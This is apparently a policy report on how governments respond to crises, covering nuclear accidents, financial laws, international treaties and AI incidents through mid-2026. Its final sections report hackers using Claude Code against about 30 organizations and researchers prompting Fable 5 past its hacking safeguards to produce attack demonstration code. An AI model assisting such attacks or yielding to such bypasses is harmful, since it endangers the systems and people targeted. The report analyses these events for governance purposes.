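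Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the September 11 attacks gave little reason to move FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. The attacks exposed failures in intelligence, immigration control and military planning, whereas emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had coped fairly well. Yet the FBI and the CIA, which had the best chance of preventing another attack, stayed out of the department, while FEMA, which was politically weaker, could not.

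Emergency managers had followed an "all-hazards" approach, which means preparing for a wide range of disasters rather than one in particular. The new national plans started from terrorist scenarios, and federal officials wrote them with little help from local managers. Federal grants bought equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Some small cities had plenty of money while New York and Washington had too little. Officials focused less on reducing the damage from natural disasters beforehand, for example by moving buildings out of flood plains.

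Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, when the new National Response Plan was only months old. Birkland considers the confused response a predictable result of these mistakes. But he notes that FEMA's decline began when the Bush administration dropped a programme that paid for local preparation, before September 2001. New Orleans officials also failed to carry out their own emergency plan, and the storm might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s. The government had moved money and expertise away from a more likely danger, but nobody can say how many lives the old arrangements would have saved.

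### Reforms that end the pressure

Governments can also satisfy the public without changing much. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, lists cosmetic measures that mask inaction as one possible response to a crisis.

After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people blamed pay schemes that had rewarded bankers for taking risks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to write a rule within nine months prohibiting pay arrangements that encouraged inappropriate risks. They published proposals in 2011 and 2016, but more than a decade after the act, when most of the public anger had passed, they had still not adopted a final rule.

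Romano explains that legislators like to leave the details to agencies because they can take credit for acting and blame the agency if the policy goes wrong. Dodd-Frank called for 400 final rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary agencies had missed 104 deadlines for rules. The act as a whole had substantial effects, since banks were spending billions of dollars to comply with it. But voters who had heard that Congress had dealt with bonuses had little reason to keep asking about them.

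A weak response can also be deliberate and sensible. Bennear (2014), in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, suggests that officials "deflect and reflect" when they do not yet understand an event. They deflect by taking symbolic steps, or steps they would have taken anyway, to avoid being pressured into a hasty rule that is hard to undo. They reflect by collecting the data they would need to understand the event and prepare for the next one. The danger is that they take the symbolic steps and never collect the data.

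### Bad luck or a new danger?

Bennear asks whether a crisis was a "bad draw" or shows that officials are in a "new world". Suppose engineers say that a dam has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and it fails. They may have been right and unlucky, or the true chance may have been one in 50. Someone who was 95 percent confident in the engineers' figure before the failure, and 5 percent confident in one in 50, should now be only about 49 percent confident in the engineers' figure. The failure is strong evidence against that figure, but it leaves the two about equally likely, which is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

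The public is usually more certain after a disaster. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, uses "policy regret" for the feeling that officials should have recognized a risk and done more about it. She observes that this feeling tends to come with an urge for major reform. The regret is often justified. After Katrina, for example, investigators found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe ones.

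Bennear defines policy regret as regret over doing too little, but governments can also regret doing too much. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can push people towards action or inaction, depending on whether examples come to mind. The same government might neglect a danger for decades and then spend too much on it after one accident.

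Nuclear power shows how hard it is to tell when a government's reaction to an accident has gone too far. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that people nearby received an average of about one millirem, less than they would get from a chest X-ray.

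Seven months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and regulators' attitudes more than faulty equipment. A valve had stuck open during the accident. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. Before the end of 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and give the company's chief executive a confidential rating, which can affect the cost of insurance. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

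Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the NRC had also tightened its rules on training, instruments and emergency planning. So the reaction did address a real cause, mostly without new laws from Congress.

It is harder to judge how much harm the rules did. The NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year, and companies had to alter half-built plants to meet the new rules. Reactors finished in the 1980s took longer to build and cost far more than earlier ones. However, construction costs had been rising since the early 1970s, and orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident. If the rules led companies to burn more coal, the air pollution may have killed people whom the rules were meant to protect, but the effect of the rules is difficult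 to separate from the effects of high interest rates and weak demand for electricity.

Economists have tried to quantify the effects of Germany's reaction to a later accident. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline, and on 30 June the Bundestag voted to close all 17 by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

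Germany's reactors did not face a comparable tsunami risk, and the government's safety commission found them better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Merkel nevertheless argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not control the risk, Germany had to reconsider the risk from its own reactors. The proposal to leave nuclear power also predated the accident, since an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002.

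The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were costing about $12 billion a year. They modelled how power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. Over 70 percent of the cost came from added air pollution, which they estimated was killing about 1,100 more people a year. Their 2022 version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which was still more than they thought the closures saved by reducing accident risk and nuclear waste.

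Critics object that the study assumed Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power without the exit, although the decision may have encouraged that investment. They also point out that German coal use has fallen since 2011, but it could have fallen faster with the reactors running. On these estimates, the exit looks like a mistake unless it greatly sped up the growth of renewable energy or the chance of a severe accident was much higher than German engineers' estimates, which Fukushima had put in doubt.

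### Should anyone legislate in a crisis?

Romano thinks the faults of Sarbanes-Oxley are typical. Under what she calls the iron law of financial regulation, Congress always responds to a financial crisis by legislating while information is scarce, and the American system of checks and balances then makes the law very hard to repeal.

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested part of this on 25 major banking laws that Congress passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten passed during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. Her estimate implies that the odds of a major law in any given year were nearly four times as high in those periods as at other times. The crisis laws also contained more regulation and were more complex, although one crisis had much less effect than the other two.

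The other 15 laws did not follow a crisis, which fits the argument in *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) that many kinds of event lead to financial laws. Romano's study also measured how much the laws regulated, and she accepts that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy. Her evidence is therefore much stronger for her account of when Congress acts than for her claim that it acts badly.

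John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, starts from the same pattern and defends crisis laws. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) uses the economist Mancur Olson's theory of why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a risky practice earns ten banks $100 million each and costs ten million investors $200 each. The investors lose $2 billion, twice what the banks gain, but no investor will spend months lobbying over $200. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organize the investors. Once the crisis passes, the banks regain their influence, regulators enforce the new law timidly, and legislators start to weaken it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He admits that crisis laws contain mistakes but thinks the industry soon gets them removed.

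Romano has the better argument about the quality of the rules. Small companies waited eight years for relief from Sarbanes-Oxley, which is hard to call soon. Coffee is more convincing about whether there would be any rules without a crisis. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby all the time, and that businesses often disagree with one another. This is a good answer for rules about company boards, where those groups are active, but a weaker one for the risk that failing banks will bring down the whole financial system. Coffee notes that investors' usual representatives may side with the banks on that subject, because limits on risk can reduce lending and employment.

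A single law can contain some rules that never go away, as Romano describes, and others that wear away, as Coffee describes. Large firms can afford to comply with complicated rules and may gain when smaller rivals cannot. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said that regulation could act as "a bit of a moat" around his business. Such a firm has much less reason to fight the paperwork than to fight limits on its bonuses. A law passed after an AI incident could likewise keep the reporting duties that burden small developers but lose the limits on what the largest ones may build.

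### Investigators, reviews and expiry dates

*Policy Shock* proposes standing agencies of experts who would identify the causes of a crisis and recommend changes. Governments usually appoint a temporary commission instead, as President Carter did after Three Mile Island, but a standing agency has trained staff who can start at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which has investigated plane crashes since 1967, also has no rules of its own to defend, because it does not write aviation rules.

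Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft and training also helped, so the board's record is only suggestive. The case studies in *Policy Shock* can't show whether the remedy works either. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in *Recalibrating risk*, the book's concluding chapter, that they chose cases where some regulatory change typically followed a crisis, because they wanted to know how it happened. Testing the remedy would require comparing similar crises with and without standing investigators.

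Kuran and Sunstein want to protect civil servants from sudden public demands and give people easy access to scientific information about risks. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticize Sunstein's later work for treating public fears too readily as errors. They argue that people disagree about risks partly because they disagree about how society should be run, and that experts have no special authority on that question. The objection is weaker against an investigator who only establishes what happened and leaves the decision to elected politicians.

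Romano's main remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. She would have crisis laws expire after five or six years. Before then, independent experts would review each law against criteria written into it, such as whether it had made banks safer at a reasonable cost, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and try out different rules on a small scale, so that the reviewers could compare the results.

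The main evidence comes from American states, 35 of which passed laws in the late 1970s to review their agencies this way. The reviews closed some minor agencies and improved how others worked, but many states lost enthusiasm because the reviews took so much time and money. Romano judges the experience a success on balance, but acknowledges that the research is scarce and mostly qualitative. The reviews also covered ordinary agencies rather than laws passed in a panic.

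Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After some short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. At a later expiry date, in 2015, Congress ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier. The deadlines forced a vote both times, but Congress made a major change only when it had new information and the public was paying attention again.

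## When have disasters led rival states to make agreements?

A national law doesn't bind developers in other countries, so some AI safety plans also aim for an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement is harder to get than a law because every state involved has to consent, while a law can pass with only a majority of legislators. Yet rivals have sometimes reached agreement within months of a frightening event. The table compares four events that people often cite when discussing whether an AI disaster could have the same effect.

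| | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | Cuban missile crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Reactor explosion, April 1986 | Tsunami and meltdowns, March 2011 | Discovery of ozone loss over Antarctica, May 1985 | Soviet missiles in Cuba, October 1962 |
| **Harm across borders** | Fallout over much of Europe | Slight | Expected worldwide, little yet observed | None, but a danger of nuclear war |
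| **Existing institution** | International Atomic Energy Agency | The same agency | UN Environment Programme | Disarmament talks, but no comparable agency |
| **Ready solution** | Voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance | Existing treaties and safety standards | A framework treaty, with substitutes in development | Earlier proposals for a hotline and a partial test ban |
| **Reaction lag** | 6 months (notification), 10 months (assistance) | 6 months to a plan, no binding rule | 3 years and 7 months | 8 months (hotline), almost 12 months (treaty) |
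| **Result** | Two binding conventions | Voluntary action plan | Binding cuts in production and use | A hotline and a binding ban on most kinds of test |

### Chernobyl: a treaty about warnings

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. It admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* reported that Norway had to slaughter large numbers of reindeer because their pasture was contaminated.

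The health risk outside the Soviet Union was small. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* cites a United Nations estimate that people in the worst-affected part of Europe would receive, over 70 years, about half the radiation the average person gets from natural sources in a year. But the fallout was easy to detect, it frightened people, and every government in its path could complain that nobody had told it.

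The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged, had worked for decades on international responses to nuclear accidents. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists a 1959 plan for sending help after an accident, a 1963 agreement with four Nordic countries, and model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. An attempt at a general treaty on assistance failed in the 1960s. Governments considered a treaty again after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), they expected negotiations to take time, so they first developed voluntary guidelines that could later serve as a basis for a treaty. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

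After Chernobyl, the IAEA's board called for two treaties, and experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, which Fischer calls a speed record for agreements between governments. The notification convention requires a state to report any nuclear accident that might spread radioactive material to another country. Under the assistance convention, states tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend. Brazil made the first request for help in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine.

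The notification convention took effect a month after its adoption, partly because only three states had to consent to it. An earlier IAEA treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft, which did not follow a comparable disaster, needed 21 ratifications, and these took almost seven years.

Neither of the 1986 conventions regulated reactor design, although the Chernobyl reactor's design had contributed to the explosion. Governments could have started from the five codes and 55 guides on nuclear power plant safety that the IAEA had just finished. But a government gives up little by promising to report accidents, whereas a binding design standard might force it to close plants that its cities depend on. The cause of the explosion was also still in dispute. At a meeting in August, Soviet officials admitted to design problems but mostly blamed the operators, and Western experts disagreed.

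Governments also wanted to keep control of their own reactors. IAEA staff had been asking for a safety treaty since the 1960s without success. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that when members adopted the two conventions, the agency's director, Hans Blix, said it would also consider compulsory minimum standards. Five years later there were still none. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the United States was among the countries that saw compulsory standards as an infringement of national sovereignty. The IAEA could review how a plant was operating only if the host country asked, and its reviews had covered just 15 percent of the world's operating power reactors.

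The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996. It requires members to have an independent regulator and a licensing system, and to report regularly to one another, but it leaves each state responsible for its own plants. So a duty to warn took effect six months after Chernobyl, while a fairly weak treaty on reactor safety took ten and a half years.

### Fukushima: the same agency, but no treaty

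The Fukushima accident has the highest rating on the IAEA's scale of nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. The agency's members responded almost as quickly as they had after Chernobyl in 1986, endorsing a voluntary Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011. One of the plan's 12 areas concerned international law, and Andrea Gioia, a senior legal officer at the IAEA, has explained that this area mainly emphasized carrying out existing treaties.

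One reason is that the most obvious gaps in the treaties had already been filled. At the time of Chernobyl in 1986, no general treaty required a country to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident, but one did by the time of Fukushima in 2011. Winds also carried most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific, so other governments had less to complain about.

Governments had avoided the remaining subject, binding reactor safety requirements, since the 1960s. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require designs that prevent long-term contamination outside a plant, and upgrades to existing reactors with the same aim. The United States and others opposed this, and in February 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The two accidents differed both in how much harm crossed borders and in which rules were missing, so it is hard to say which difference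 mattered more.

### The ozone treaty was already under way

Much of the work behind the 1987 Montreal Protocol came before the discovery of the ozone hole, though people often describe the treaty as the world's response to it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments began negotiating a treaty through the UN Environment Programme in 1982 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but governments agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol that would.

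British scientists published their discovery of the hole eight weeks later. Springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which nobody had predicted. The news alarmed the public and made the danger easy to picture. It probably made governments more willing to accept deep cuts, but it did not start the negotiations. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiators had set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. The measurements that tied the hole firmly to CFCs came out shortly after countries signed the protocol in September 1987, and they had a clearer effect. The protocol had required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 its members decided to phase them out completely.

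Industry had changed its position in the meantime. DuPont, the largest producer, had long fought regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits. It did not yet sell a full range of substitutes, but said it could in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. American producers also feared that if their government restricted CFCs on its own, they would lose business to European rivals, whereas a treaty would apply to those rivals too.

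Rival states still bargained over the details. The Soviet Union, for example, won an exception for CFC factories that it was already building.

Of the three binding outcomes in the table, the Montreal Protocol placed the tightest limits on what countries could make, and it also took the longest. The lag was three years and seven months counted from May 1985, or more than 14 years counted from Molina and Rowland's warning.

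### The missile crisis: old proposals and an easier bargain

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war for almost two weeks. Messages between their leaders travelled slowly, and American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

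Both the hotline and the test ban had been proposed before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had proposed faster emergency communications at disarmament talks in Geneva in April 1962. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and the British offered a narrower treaty that left out underground tests, which are the hardest to detect from abroad. The Soviet Union rejected it, then accepted a very similar treaty a year later.

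The crisis is the most plausible reason for the change of mind, though not the only one. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had other reasons to want better relations with Washington. Radioactive fallout from the tests had also worried people around the world for years.

Three governments finished the test ban treaty in about ten days of talks in Moscow, without an international agency to draft it. They could move quickly partly because the treaty required no inspectors and let both superpowers continue the arms race by testing underground. The Chernobyl conventions were also quick, because governments left out the subject on which they most disliked outside control.

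### Five conditions, and how well they hold up

People who work on AI governance have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot.

1. **Institutional capacity.** A body already exists that has technical expertise and that rival states trust to bring them together.
2. **Clear attribution.** Nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm.
3. **Harm across borders.** Several countries suffer directly, so they share the problem.
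4. **Political alignment.** The main powers each see an advantage in agreeing.
5. **An available solution.** Someone has already worked out a response that governments can adopt quickly.

The list is sensible, and the agreement to report nuclear accidents fits every condition on it. The other cases fit less well. The missile crisis did no harm across borders, and no agency had the role that the IAEA had after Chernobyl. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. So at least three of the conditions are helpful rather than necessary.

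Even the five together do not guarantee a treaty. After Chernobyl, the IAEA had expertise and a full set of safety codes, and the fallout had crossed many borders. Governments adopted a treaty on accident notification but refused one on reactor safety. They disagreed about how much to blame the reactor's design, but they mainly objected to giving up control, which comes under political alignment.

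Whether governments wanted an agreement is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because the best evidence that they did is that they signed one. Anyone who scores a past case already knows how it ended. In early 1987, an observer might well have decided that the United States was not ready for an ozone treaty. Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Histories of the Montreal Protocol now describe the same government as one of its champions.

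Four cases are also too few to test five conditions. Each condition is either present or absent, so there are 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. All four cases are famous, three of them partly because of the agreements that followed, so they have the same selection problem as histories of disasters and national laws. Rival states have also made agreements without a disaster, such as the 1959 treaty that kept military bases out of Antarctica. A better test would have people score the conditions for many more events without knowing what happened next.

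Chatham House, a London research institute, drew a partly different list from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. Its four factors are how people frame the crisis, whether someone has legitimate authority to act quickly, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. It also thinks that the most promising crises for cooperation are those that harm all the major powers equally. This fits the missile crisis, in which both sides faced destruction, better than Chernobyl, where the Soviet Union suffered by far the most.

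The WannaCry cyberattack is a useful case to add because it is closer to AI than the others and produced no treaty. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and did around $8 billion of damage. Britain, where it disrupted hospitals, reorganized its response to cyberattacks. Very little changed internationally, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Another explanation is that governments blamed hackers linked to North Korea, so the attack looked like one state's crime rather than a shared danger. Both lists include existing institutions and aligned incentives, which is some reason to take those two factors more seriously. However, both lists came from looking back at cases whose outcomes were known.

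### Which conditions does AI meet?

As of late 2026, no international body for AI is comparable to the IAEA of 1986. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both limited to non-military uses. The panel can assess evidence but has no mandate to prescribe policy. A network of national AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 without China, lets governments compare methods of testing models but cannot compel developers to open their records. The European Union can investigate and fine companies under its AI law, but it cannot act for the United States or China. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help them exchange warnings but is not a body of independent experts.

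Attribution will depend on the incident. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout with its own instruments, but after an AI incident, much of the best evidence may be in the developer's logs, which a rival government may be unable to see or unwilling to believe. Harm across borders is the easiest condition to meet, since software can spread widely within a day, as WannaCry did. But an accident inside one company or army might look like a domestic matter.

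The United States and China have little political alignment on AI. Leaders in both countries regard it as a source of economic and military strength, and Chatham House judges that progress on binding international rules has stalled. An incident could change that if both governments came to see the technology itself as the threat. If only one country suffered, its rival might see an opportunity instead.

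An agreement on warnings could build on national rules for reporting AI incidents, though it would also need the criteria for international coordination that Gomez and colleagues found missing. Limits on training powerful models are much further off, because each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. The same kind of problem held up a full nuclear test ban for years.

An AI disaster is therefore more likely to produce an early agreement on warnings or emergency contact than one on which systems companies may build. The first could come within a year if drafts already existed. A plan that needs the second should allow for several years of negotiation, and for the possibility that governments settle for a voluntary promise, as they did on reactor safety after Fukushima.

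## What did governments do after AI incidents before July 2026?

The table compares six of the best-known AI incidents and capability surprises that governments reacted to between late 2022 and June 2026. It covers AI episodes because earthquakes, oil spills and reactor accidents are only rough guides to how governments will treat AI. The table lists industry-wide rules separately from other official acts, such as orders to a single company, because industry-wide rules usually took much longer.

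| Episode | Became public | First notable official act | First binding rules for an industry or the public | Reaction lag | Did the rules address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | Italian order to OpenAI, March 2023 | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 | 8 months | Partly |
| Suicide of a boy who used a companion chatbot | October 2024 | Texas investigation, December 2024 | New York law, November 2025; California's SB 243, January 2026 | 12 and 14 months | Partly |
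| Espionage using Claude Code | November 2025 | Request to testify in Congress, November 2025 | None clearly linked to it | None | No rule |
| Sexual images made with Grok | January 2026 | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | British criminal offence, February 2026; EU ban, December 2026 | 1 and 11 months | Mostly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | White House talks with companies, April 2026 | None; a voluntary framework in June | None | No binding rule |
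| Bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards | June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | None; the controls covered one company | None | Disputed |

### ChatGPT and the laws already in progress

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data leak and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and restored the service within a month. The authority could act quickly because European privacy law already gave it the power.

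China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. It made providers responsible for what their services generated, including content the government considered politically harmful. The timing and subject suggest that ChatGPT prompted the rules, but Chinese regulators had adopted related rules on synthetic media five days before ChatGPT came out.

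The European Union's AI Act is an even clearer case of an event changing a law already in progress. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. Member states agreed on a version covering general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the release to have been the reason. But in June 2023 the European Parliament added detailed duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models that products like ChatGPT are built on. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, 32 months after the release.

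Most of the other well-known responses were voluntary or did not last. Britain held an international AI safety summit in November 2023, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Just before the summit, President Joe Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release, but the timing alone does not show that ChatGPT caused it, and the White House had published AI principles before the release. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

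### A death with a name attached

The suicides of two teenagers plainly helped bring about SB 243, a California law regulating chatbots that play characters and companions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs such chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025. He cited Setzer's death, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. While legislators were still considering it, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

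SB 243 requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Legislators dropped a provision against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot. The law therefore deals better with conversations about suicide than with the months of dependence that may come before them.

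In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, but no comparable law followed. This may be partly because his widow spoke under a changed name, whereas Garcia identified her son, sued the company and lobbied legislators. Another possible reason is that companion chatbots had become much more popular by 2024.

### Grok and a bill meant to simplify the rules

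In early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international outcry by turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. In February the British government brought into force a law that Parliament had passed the year before, making it an offence to create such images without consent.

The EU had no such offence ready, but it did have a bill that legislators could amend. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes, explains that the original proposal did not ban sexual deepfakes. Member states and the Parliament each added a ban in March 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light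 to simplification of EU rules* describes the ban as coming "in the wake of the scandal involving Grok", and Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, makes the same connection. The Grok scandal very probably led to the ban, since legislators added it to an existing proposal within three months.

The ban also fits the problem fairly well. The AI Act's existing prohibitions did not cover these systems, as the Commission acknowledged in a report summarized in *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. A ban only on apps sold for undressing people would have missed Grok, which has many other uses. Legislators therefore included any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless its provider has taken adequate technical measures to prevent it. The ban applies from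 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Hacking abilities and a voluntary framework

Also in November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. A committee of the House of Representatives asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and the House held a hearing in December. No binding rule clearly resulted from the campaign. Hacking was already illegal, and the victims were mostly unnamed organizations.

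The White House reacted more strongly in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted access because it feared hackers could use the model to attack critical infrastructure. By early May the administration was considering an executive order on testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) called this an apparent change of mind by an administration that had once dismissed AI safety measures.

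The draft order set up a voluntary review in which companies could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him that morning and passed on industry fears that the review would turn into a licensing system and help China catch up.

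Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that this version cut the maximum period from 90 days to 30. The National Security Agency would use secret tests to decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. The order required federal agencies to strengthen their computer systems, but it placed no duties on developers and explicitly ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

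It is harder to say how much of this Mythos caused. The order does not mention the model. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration was considering the order after Mythos's debut, and the order's subject is consistent with a link. But one source told Axios that officials had been working on a related framework for testing AI used by government before Mythos appeared. The Commerce Department also had existing agreements to test leading companies' models. Mythos probably explains why the White House acted that spring, but several of the ideas were older.

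The order addressed the danger that Mythos had revealed, but only for companies that agreed to take part. The framework was still voluntary in November 2026, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after ruling out mandatory licences, the administration forced a new Anthropic model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of it on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work.

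On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at Anthropic. Anthropic did not comply at once, and the Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Trump had agreed with Amazon's concerns. Since Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

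Amazon's report triggered the suspension, but people disagree about why the government reacted so forcefully. Sacks, who was again advising the White House, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass. Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion with the company.

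Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The White House had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), because a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision.

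Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

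If the government was worried about the bypass itself, export controls were a poor remedy, because an American could have used it just as easily. They make more sense if officials were mainly worried about China, although Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products. The controls did give the government leverage. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also stops more harmless requests. It also promised to cooperate with the government on future releases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day.

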